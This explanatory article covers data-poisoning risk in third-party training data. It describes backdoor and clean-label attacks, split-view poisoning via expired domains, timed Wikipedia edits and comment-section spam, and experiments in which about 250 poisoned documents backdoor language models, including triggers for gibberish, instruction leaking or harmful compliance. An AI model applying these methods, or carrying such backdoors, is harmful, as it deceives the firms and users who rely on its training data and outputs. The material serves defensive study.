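# Data poisoning risks when firms rely on third-party training datasets

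## How outside data enters a company's model, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Companies train and test AI systems on third-party datasets, meaning data they did not collect or label themselves. This data reaches them through a data supply chain, the sequence of people, firms and systems that collect, label, store, filter and deliver it before a model uses it. An attacker who can alter the data anywhere along that chain does not need to break into the company, and the company can rarely inspect the whole chain. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden sabotage of AI models, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made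 models it relies on.

### Four ingredients of one hiring model

A company that wants software to sort job applications into those a recruiter should read and those to reject might start from a language model that another developer offers for download. That developer has already done the pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, usually from the web. Anyone able to publish or edit a page that the developer copied could have altered that text, and so could the developer's own staff. Whoever controls the site that hosts the finished model could replace the model itself. The company receives the model's weights (a file of numbers) and can observe how the model answers, but it usually never sees the pretraining text. Reese and colleagues describe a buyer's view of the original training data as often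 limited or entirely absent.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to shape how the model behaves. For this the company takes an open dataset of CVs and job adverts from a university's website. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) says such a company should ask whether the university made the dataset or hosts it for someone else, and whether outsiders can upload whatever they like. The company can read every row, but the rows don't show where they came from or whether anyone has changed them. It can also compare checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A match shows only that the download is the same as the published version. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), points out in *Artificial intelligence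 and machine learning* that the check misses any change made before publication. Sherman makes the same point about encryption and access controls, which protect scraped data only once the company holds it.

The company then buys 50,000 past applications, each labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable". A data broker may have gathered them, and a vendor may have paid contractors to read and label them. Any of these people can change an entry, and one bribed labeller may handle thousands. The company receives the text and the labels, and can ask its own recruiters to reread a sample. But suitability is a matter of judgement, so a planted label may pass for a difference of opinion.

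Last, the company adds its own hiring records. These are easier to trace, because the company knows the systems they come from and can question the people who run them. But they can still be poisoned. Applicants wrote most of the text and recruiters entered the outcomes, and Reese and colleagues stress that insiders start with legitimate access. Software that watches industrial plants for cyberattacks has a similar weakness, because operators often retrain it on signals from the plant itself. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the software later misses a real attack.

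The finished model also needs to be tested, and the cheapest way to do this is to hold back part of the purchased dataset. Sherman treats testing data as a separate component of the supply chain and notes that one dataset can be used for both training and testing. When it is, the supplier's errors are in the test data too, so if the model repeats a planted mistake, the test counts it as correct. Testing for bias may bring in more outside data, because it requires demographic data (age, sex, ethnicity) that the employer may not hold.

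### Who supplies the data, and why companies take it

The largest suppliers are web crawls, which draw on whatever people put online. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has copied web pages since 2007 and, by Sherman's account, offers more than 250 billion of them for free.

Some publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and each buyer downloads the pages or images from them. The buyer gets whatever the addresses serve on the day of download, which may differ from what the dataset's compilers saw, for instance because someone has since bought an expired domain.

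Open repositories such as Kaggle and GitHub host datasets from a wide community of contributors, as do universities and Amazon Web Services. A firm may learn little about who made a file from the name of the website that hosts it. Many of these suppliers are also customers. Amazon, for example, distributes other parties' datasets and builds AI products from training data, so a tampered file can pass through several reputable organizations.

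Labelling contractors and data brokers sell human judgements and private records that are not readily available on the web. NIST notes that developers of language models may gather fine-tuning data from large numbers of people, for example by asking them which of two answers they prefer. Each participant then has a little control over the result.

Firms can also get training text from a newer kind of supplier, another firm's model that writes it on demand. The text reflects whatever that model learned, so the buyer also depends on the data used to train it. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which a larger model learns to imitate a small sabotaged one and picks up its hidden behaviour. The attack works on the models' internal representations as well as their outputs, so it suggests but does not establish a risk to buyers who receive only plain text.

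Companies depend on outside data largely because models need so much of it. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for efficient training, and no company writes that much itself. Companies also use ready-made models to reduce computing costs. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) observed in *BadNets* that training a large image network often took weeks on many processors, while adapting a ready-made one could take a few hours on one. Two days before a major conference deadline that year, the price of a 16-processor machine at Amazon had hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. Expertise is also scarce. In Sherman's example, someone building a Portuguese speech system needs Portuguese data to train and test it, and possibly data from Brazil alone.

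### The attacker's access, knowledge and aim

The data an attacker can change depends on their place in the supply chain. A stranger who plants a web page controls some text but no labels. A labelling contractor controls labels but perhaps not the text, and a broker may control both. NIST treats control over labels as a separate capability for this reason.

Attacks range from "white-box", in which the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings, to "black-box", in which the attacker knows almost nothing about the system. A malicious data seller falls between the two, knowing everything about the dataset but hardly anything about what the buyer will do with it. *Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, assumes this kind of attacker, who may alter a released dataset but neither knows nor can influence the victim's model or training procedure.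 If the dataset has N items and the poisoning rate, the share of items the attacker may poison, is r, the attacker's budget is B = ⌊rN⌋ items. At a rate of 1%, the budget for the 50,000 purchased applications is 500.

The oldest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse overall. NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers fed a filter spam messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block good messages, until it was of little use. Such damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. An attacker who only flips labels may also need to poison a large share of the data.

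An attacker may instead want to change only a model's answers about one subject or group. In the hiring example, the attacker could make the model reject graduates of a particular college. NIST describes attacks on whole subpopulations that require little knowledge of the model and a number of poisoned items proportional to the group's size. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack, because if the group makes up 2% of applicants, the model could misjudge every one of them and lose at most two percentage points. NIST calls targeted attacks notoriously hard to defend against and cites an impossibility result for subpopulation attacks.

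A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or pattern, called the trigger. The hiring model might judge most applicants sensibly but recommend everyone whose cover letter contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker has to poison the training data and then get the trigger into an input that the finished model receives. The second step is difficult with many systems but easy with one that reads job applications, because applicants write the inputs.

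*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, while NIST lists them separately. The separation is useful to a buyer because an audit that looks at the right group can expose a targeted attack with ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore argues for measuring the attack success rate alongside accuracy on clean data. This rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended, and only someone who knows or guesses the trigger can compute it.

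### Poison with wrong labels and poison with right ones

The crude way to plant the backdoor in the hiring model is to take weak applications, insert the phrase and label them "suitable". Little else in the text explains the label, so the model learns to rely on the phrase. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that a recruiter who reads one of those rows will probably notice something is wrong.

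In a clean-label attack, the trigger phrase goes only into applications that deserve to pass. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that researchers generally consider this harder to do because the contents already fit the label, so the model is less likely to learn the trigger. The attack is also harder to catch. In a clean-label attack on a hate-speech filter, for example, the poisoned items labelled harmless contain no hate speech, so a reader who checks the labels finds nothing to correct.

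Clean-label poison can also work without a trigger. In one method that *SAGE* (2026) tests, the attacker alters training examples so that the model's internal representation of them is close to that of one chosen target. The altered examples keep their correct label, and the model then tends to give the target that label too.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) finds that these methods typically require more computation, more knowledge of the victim's model or substitute data. NIST adds that they usually need more poisoned samples, but considers them the more realistic threat because in many supply chains the attacker doesn't control the labels. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared platform and antivirus software labels it. Similarly, when a vendor pays honest people to label text from strangers, an attacker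 can supply the text but not choose its labels.

### What poisoning is easily confused with

Much bad data does not come from an attacker. If the hiring company's recruiters passed over older applicants for years, a model trained on its records will learn to do the same. A contractor who shifts a spreadsheet column by one row can mislabel thousands of people by accident. The Australian Signals Directorate classes low-quality and biased data as "not an intentional attack". Joint guidance from the NSA (2025), the FBI and other agencies separates maliciously modified data from data drift, in which the world changes and old data no longer matches it.

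Poisoning is hard to tell from error in practice because the difference is intent, which can't be reliably detected from a file. A buyer who finds skewed labels may know that the data is bad without knowing whether someone skewed it deliberately. Reese and colleagues found that models develop "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger.

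An attacker can tamper with a finished model without access to its training data, by changing the weights or building a malicious component into the model's design. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers showed how a name resembling a legitimate source's could trick people into downloading an altered language model. If the hiring company had downloaded a model like this, inspecting its datasets would not have revealed the tampering. Fine-tuning might not have removed it either, since NIST cites backdoors that persisted through both fine-tuning and additional safety training. To the buyer, a model with edited weights looks the same as one with poisoned pretraining data, because each arrives as a single downloaded file.

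Many systems also look up documents when they answer, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the hiring software searches the web for an applicant's former employer, and someone has planted a page there with false praise for that applicant. The page can change the recommendation without changing the model, and the effect ends once the software stops retrieving it. NIST therefore distinguishes control over training data from control over the documents a model reads while running. But Reese and colleagues describe malicious records in an AI agent's store of documents as "knowledge poisoning", so a headline about poisoned AI may refer to something that retraining would not fix.

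### BadNets and the risk of outsourced training

*BadNets*, which NIST credits with the first backdoor poisoning attack, was an early description of the danger to companies that buy part of their AI from others. Gu and colleagues studied outsourced training, in which a customer sends a network design to a trainer, gets trained weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on held-out examples reaches an agreed level. A malicious trainer has to reach that level on ordinary inputs while making the network fail on inputs that contain a chosen trigger.

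Their first experiment used handwritten digits. They added copies of training images to the training set, each with a single bright pixel in one corner and a false label, and tried all 90 combinations of true and false digit. Each network gave the false label for at least 99.91% of images with the pixel, while its error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The customer tests only on clean images, so all of these networks would have passed.

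The researchers then tested US street signs, using a small sticker as the trigger. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while their average accuracy on clean signs stayed within three points of the unpoisoned network's 90%. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the poisoned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

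The backdoor also partly survived retraining on clean Swedish signs. On stickered images, the retrained network was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for one retrained from a clean network. The larger 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract was measured after the researchers took the neurons that responded to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by twenty. A data supplier could not have tampered with the model in this way.

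The *BadNets* experiments apply only partly to purchased data. The attacker ran the whole training process, and in some of the digit runs the researchers had to adjust training settings to get the network to learn at all. They reported success with backdoored images making up "only 10%" of the training set. A dishonest vendor could poison that share of a labelled dataset, but nobody could poison a tenth of the web. Later work studied web-scale data and much smaller amounts of poison, as few as about 250 documents in one set of pretraining experiments.

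## Measurements of how outsiders can alter datasets that companies use

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training data. That assumption needs checking when the data is copied from millions of websites, because an outsider doesn't know which pages a company will copy or which ones its filters will discard. Two studies measured how far an outsider could alter real datasets, without putting poisoned data into anything a company might download.

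### Buying expired web addresses

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, which the nonprofit LAION released in 2022, contains more than five billion addresses, each with a caption. Storing and redistributing the images themselves, several hundred terabytes of other people's pictures, would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. The captions are fixed in the list, but whoever controls an address can change the image that people download from it.

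Website owners rent their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed one controls every address under it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues called the resulting attack split-view poisoning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, revised 2024), because later downloaders get different content from what the dataset's compilers saw. They receive the new owner's pictures with the old captions, and the attacker doesn't need to know who will download the dataset or when.

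"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" measured how much of a dataset an outsider could control by buying expired domains. The study looked up every domain in ten datasets, from two data centres, in May 2022 and again in August. It counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as buyable only if a registrar was also offering it for sale. It excluded names that squatters already held.

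| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Checksums for the images, by 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | added after the study |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | added after the study |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | added after the study |
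| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | only a kind that attackers can fool |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | added after the study |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | added after the study |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | none |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | yes |
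| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | yes |

The first three rows are the parts of LAION-5B. Older lists of image addresses generally had a larger share of expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 was already enough to buy the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses, and some of the domains collected early had expired before the release.

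The study's best-known figure is that $60 a year, at July 2023 prices, would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people are still downloading the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. Their servers answered every image request with "not found", so nobody's data changed. To separate dataset downloads from ordinary web traffic, they counted only computers that requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, and only if those images made up at least half of the computer's requests. By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. CC-3M, by then four years old, accounted for at least 29 downloads a month.

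The researchers then tested whether such small shares matter by training an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M. An attacker who buys domains can't rewrite captions, so they searched domains that were for sale for images whose captions already contained the word they wanted, such as "apple". They replaced 1,000 of those images with a single unrelated image, to teach the model that it showed an apple. The attack succeeded for six of ten target images. In a parallel test, they used captions marked as unsafe, and an image generator's safety filter then flagged nine of ten harmless pictures. Each target required replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and the domains for each group of ten targets cost less than $1,000. These success rates are rough, because they come from ten targets per test and a single trained model. But the researchers poisoned only images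 that an outsider could have replaced, a constraint that most poisoning experiments leave out.

The researchers also checked whether anyone had already done this by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. Among the CC-3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, which belonged to a squatter showing advertisements. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M, nearly half the dataset, no longer matched the originals. None of the few thousand domains they sampled looked malicious. Because so many images change for innocent reasons, a buyer can infer very little about tampering from a change alone.

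### Whether those datasets are still exposed

Six of the ten datasets gained checksums after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Companies that check them can reject any picture that has changed, but checking is usually optional. The most popular download tool, img2dataset, accounted for 77% of the traffic to the researchers' domains, and the researchers added an option to verify checksums. The tool's page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, lists the option as off by default and suggests it to anyone who wants "to be extra safe". Turning it on also rejects many harmless images, because websites constantly resize and recompress their pictures. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums.

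LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023, after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse images, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that it had calculated checksums for the original images in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It was able to compare these checksums with lists from child-protection organisations and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any images. Re-LAION-5B is still a list of addresses, so buyers have to check the images they download against the checksums themselves.

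People still use LAION's list of image addresses. The download page for one English-language portion showed 1,781 downloads in a month, though some people who downloaded the list may never have fetched the images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes drawing 10,000 image-caption pairs from the same list. The procedure included checking that each address still responded, which an attacker's server would also do.

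The reviewers who accepted the study for a 2024 security conference complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks, and that three more had appeared without checksums since the study was first published. Both points seem right. Checksums are an old and well-understood remedy, but a company that downloads a dataset from a list of URLs with the default settings still doesn't get that protection. The $60 price is out of date because it reflects the domains that had expired by 2022 and what registrars charged in 2023.

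### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Dataset builders take Wikipedia's text from snapshots rather than the live site. Snapshots are complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, publishes on a schedule. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and although volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, a false sentence stays in a snapshot if it is in the article when the snapshot program copies it. Carlini and colleagues use the term front-running for an edit timed to enter a snapshot before volunteers remove it.

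In 2022, snapshots of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month. A program copied the articles in a fixed order, which took nearly a day. Researchers used the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They were also unsure of the true copying times by up to about half an hour on average, so they assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the copy. In 18 months of edit history, they found that about 32% of reversals of bad edits took more than an hour.

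Their estimate combines these two measurements. A malicious edit ends up in the snapshot only if it is made before the program reaches the article and nobody undoes it before then. They calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot, averaged over all articles and using the lead time that maximizes this share.

The paper presents this figure as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but it makes more sense as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans accounts and addresses used for bad edits, so nobody could try every article, as the researchers acknowledge. They also chose the lead time with hindsight, which may inflate the estimate, although it could still be too low because they allowed only one attempt per article and took their reversal times from bad edits that somebody noticed. A plausible false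 sentence might last much longer than ordinary vandalism. The researchers didn't test this with their own edits because they considered it unethical.

Wikipedias in other languages were often easier targets than the English one. Of the 35 examined, 22 had a higher success rate, and the rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller sites take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict the timing of the copy more accurately. Builders of multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

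The Wikimedia Foundation stopped the mid-month snapshots in January 2026 and began publishing files from a new export system, according to its engineers' work log, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). The foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page now discourages use of the older text files, although the engineers plan to keep producing one popular file of articles with the old system. According to the foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), the new files come with checksums. Checksums can't detect a front-running edit because the edit is already in the file when it is published.

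Carlini and colleagues had suggested copying articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot while moderators caught up. Neither suggestion appears in the foundation's engineering notes. Monthly publication gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but the foundation still copies a live site on a schedule. The 6.5% figure applies to the 2022 system, and the new one would have to be measured separately.

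### Posting comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could add text to other web pages by posting automatically in the comment sections of thousands of sites, as propaganda campaigns already do.

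A comment has to pass three stages to get into a training dataset. The page must take comments, the software that extracts text from the page must keep the comment, and the page must then survive the filters that remove junk. The researchers measured each stage as a share of what passed the one before, so the chance of getting through all three is their product:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment extracted) × P(page survives filtering)

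The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl collection and detected comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived copies with short planted questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction software used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of them. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's own filters. Simple rules about length, repetition and symbols passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of the pages that were left. About 5.5% of the pages passed all three filters.

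Multiplying the values measured at each stage (0.034, 0.719 and 0.055) gives 0.0013, or 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without a derivation, so 0.13% is the figure to use.

The filters offer little protection against planted comments because they evaluate whole pages. A travel article with one planted comment passes or fails largely on the article's merits. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, and the researchers did not consider the difference significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve.

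Graf and colleagues set the attacker's goal at 250 surviving documents because earlier pretraining experiments planted backdoors with about that many. At a rate of 0.0013 surviving documents per page attempted, the attacker must try to post on roughly 190,000 pages. Most attempts end immediately because 96.6% of pages have no comments. About 6,500 pages would receive a comment, a volume that automated posting can handle.

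The true number of attempts is probably higher, perhaps several times higher, partly because a page that displays comments may not accept them from strangers. In a separate, larger tally in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23%, let people post without an account. If that share held for the main sample, an attacker without accounts would need more than 800,000 attempts. Spam filters and moderators would also block some comments, and the archived pages don't show how many. The sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, whereas a new comment has no effect until a crawler visits the page again. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages, and even one million is within reach of a well-organised spam operation.

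The paper's comparison with Wikipedia is less convincing. Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 is indeed smaller than 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents, but an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that takes comments to reach that many documents.

### Advertisements and machine rewriting

An attacker can easily put text on thousands of sites by buying advertisements, but that text seems unlikely to reach Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Almost 93% of the slots were empty. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running it.

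The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code. Most slots filled up, but three-quarters of the advertisements sat in separate frames, whose contents browsers keep apart from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all either the advertising system's own filler or stray code, not text from advertisers. The networks isolate advertisements for their own reasons, but this also keeps them out of training data. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner places directly, so the result doesn't extend to them.

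Some dataset builders now have a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds in pages that had passed the filters, then had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, survived in 1.2%, and passages meant to teach it to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. The fourth kind paired harmful answers with a trigger, and 70% of the answers survived but only 6.7% of the triggers did.

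The estimate of 190,000 attempts relies on a target of 250 documents, which comes from experiments on backdoors. A backdoor works only if its trigger survives in the training data. If a company rewrites its web data, an attacker using an odd string as a trigger would therefore need far more comments than the estimate implies. The attacker would do better with ordinary claims, but 250 documents is not an established threshold for those.

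### From planted comments to a changed model

Graf and colleagues tested ordinary claims in a separate training experiment. They wrote short exchanges favouring one company in each of three pairs: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. They mixed these into Dolma 3 web text at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the training tokens, and pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They then tested each model on statements that were not in its training data, each in two versions with the company names swapped, and recorded how often the model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version.

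Unpoisoned models did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows the increase in percentage points for poisoned models. The last column shows how much of that increase remained after instruction training, a form of fine-tuning in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. These examples contained no poison.

| Model size (parameters) | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.01% | Pretrained, 0.1% | After instruction training, 0.1% |
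| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining clearly created the preference, and at the highest poisoning rate its strength varied little with model size. Instruction training then removed most of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. With only 20 test statements for each pair of companies, it is hard to tell a remaining shift of two or three points from noise. When the poison lacked the labels that made the exchanges look like a chat or a list of questions and answers, the pretrained models shifted about as much as they had with the labels, but the largest model showed no effect after instruction training.

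The training experiment used much more poison than a comment campaign of the size estimated earlier would supply, so these results don't show that such a campaign would change a model's opinions. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, or 40 per parameter. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, about 520,000 of those tokens were poison, enough for roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers planted. At a success rate of 0.13%, planting that many would take attempts on nearly eight million pages. At the same poisoning rate, the smallest model received only about 500 comments' worth, which may be why it shifted less. Graf and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of poison that works.

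The risk to a company depends largely on what kind of model it uses. A finished chatbot has already been through instruction training, usually more extensive than in this experiment. The hiring company described earlier might instead download a model straight after pretraining and fine-tune it on job applications alone. Such a model could keep more of a planted preference, although the researchers didn't test that kind of fine-tuning. They also didn't check whether the models would express the planted opinion unprompted in conversation, since they only compared the probabilities of prepared sentences. 1.3 billion parameters is also small for a commercial language model.

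The estimate of how many comments get through has a similar limitation, because the researchers used Dolma 3's published filters to stand in for those that companies keep secret. The success rate would be close to zero at a company that strips out comments before training, and higher than estimated at one with looser filters. Attackers who target an open dataset can test their text against the real filters, an advantage they lack with a private dataset.

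The figure also applies only to English, because the filters discard pages in other languages. Graf and colleagues suspect that smaller languages are more vulnerable, since an attacker could fill a larger share of the available text with the same number of comments, but they did not measure whether this is so.

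## Training experiments on how much poisoned data is enough

The 250-document figure that Graf and colleagues used as their target dates from October 2025. Before then, researchers who poisoned pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which implied that models with larger training sets were harder to poison.

### The fixed-percentage assumption

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining text still affects a model after its developer has turned it into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on text of which an attacker had written 0.1%. They then put each model through instruction training and preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers which one people prefer.

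The researchers tried four kinds of poison. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the text it had been given (which might be confidential) or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and trained the model to favor one product over another or to state a falsehood as fact. Only the harmful-request backdoor had no measurable effect on the safety of the finished chatbots. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, producing gibberish in up to 100% of replies when the trigger was present. It still clearly worked when the researchers cut the poisoned share of the training data to 0.001%.

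Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the percentage or the amount of poisoned data mattered. The difference is important because developers generally train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, if an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, a model 20 times larger requires 20 times as much poisoned data.

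Zhang and colleagues considered poisoning 0.1% of the training data practical. They reasoned that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the dataset they sampled from, and so control about 0.27% of that dataset. But 6.5% is the success rate of a single edit, so an attacker would have to try to edit every article to reach 0.27%.

### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage of the training data. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that much text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, ranging from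 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

The poison was a version of the gibberish backdoor. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model.

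Their measure was perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the typical token had a probability of about 1%. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text was noticeably degraded.

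With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers did not test any number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor could be well below 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the 0.1% assumption.

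| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The older results are reasonably consistent with the newer ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.001% of the data was one million tokens, more than twice the amount that worked in the newer study. The comparison is rough because the documents in the two studies had different forms.

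### Why more clean text gave so little protection

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which compensates for the extra clean text they train on. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a fixed size, the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models were about equally easy to poison whether they trained on half or double the usual amount of text. Perhaps ordinary text offers little protection because it doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never learns a different response to it. The researchers did not test this.

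The researchers also tested whether the result applied only to attacks that produce gibberish. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

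How the poisoned examples were spread across training made some difference. A model learns in small updates, each based on a batch of examples, and when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. This shouldn't hinder an attacker who plants documents on the web, because those documents would normally be scattered through the training data.

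### Training runs closer to commercial size

A model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens is small by commercial standards, and many developers train for much longer than the 20-token rule suggests. The best evidence from longer runs comes from Gaperon, a set of open French and English models from the French research institute Inria. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining so that other researchers would have realistic models to study. One trigger switches the model's output from English to French and the other from English to German.

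The Gaperon models have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The training data included 25,600 poisoned examples for each trigger, and the models saw each example once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the triggers made the smallest model switch to French 91.2% of the time and to German 89.6%. The largest model switched to French 99.3% of the time and to German 99.0%.

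So a backdoor can form in a training run of several trillion tokens. But Godey and colleagues used about a hundred times as many poisoned examples per trigger as Souly and colleagues needed, and did not test whether fewer would work. Whether 250 documents would be enough at this scale is unknown.

### Harms that still depend on the percentage

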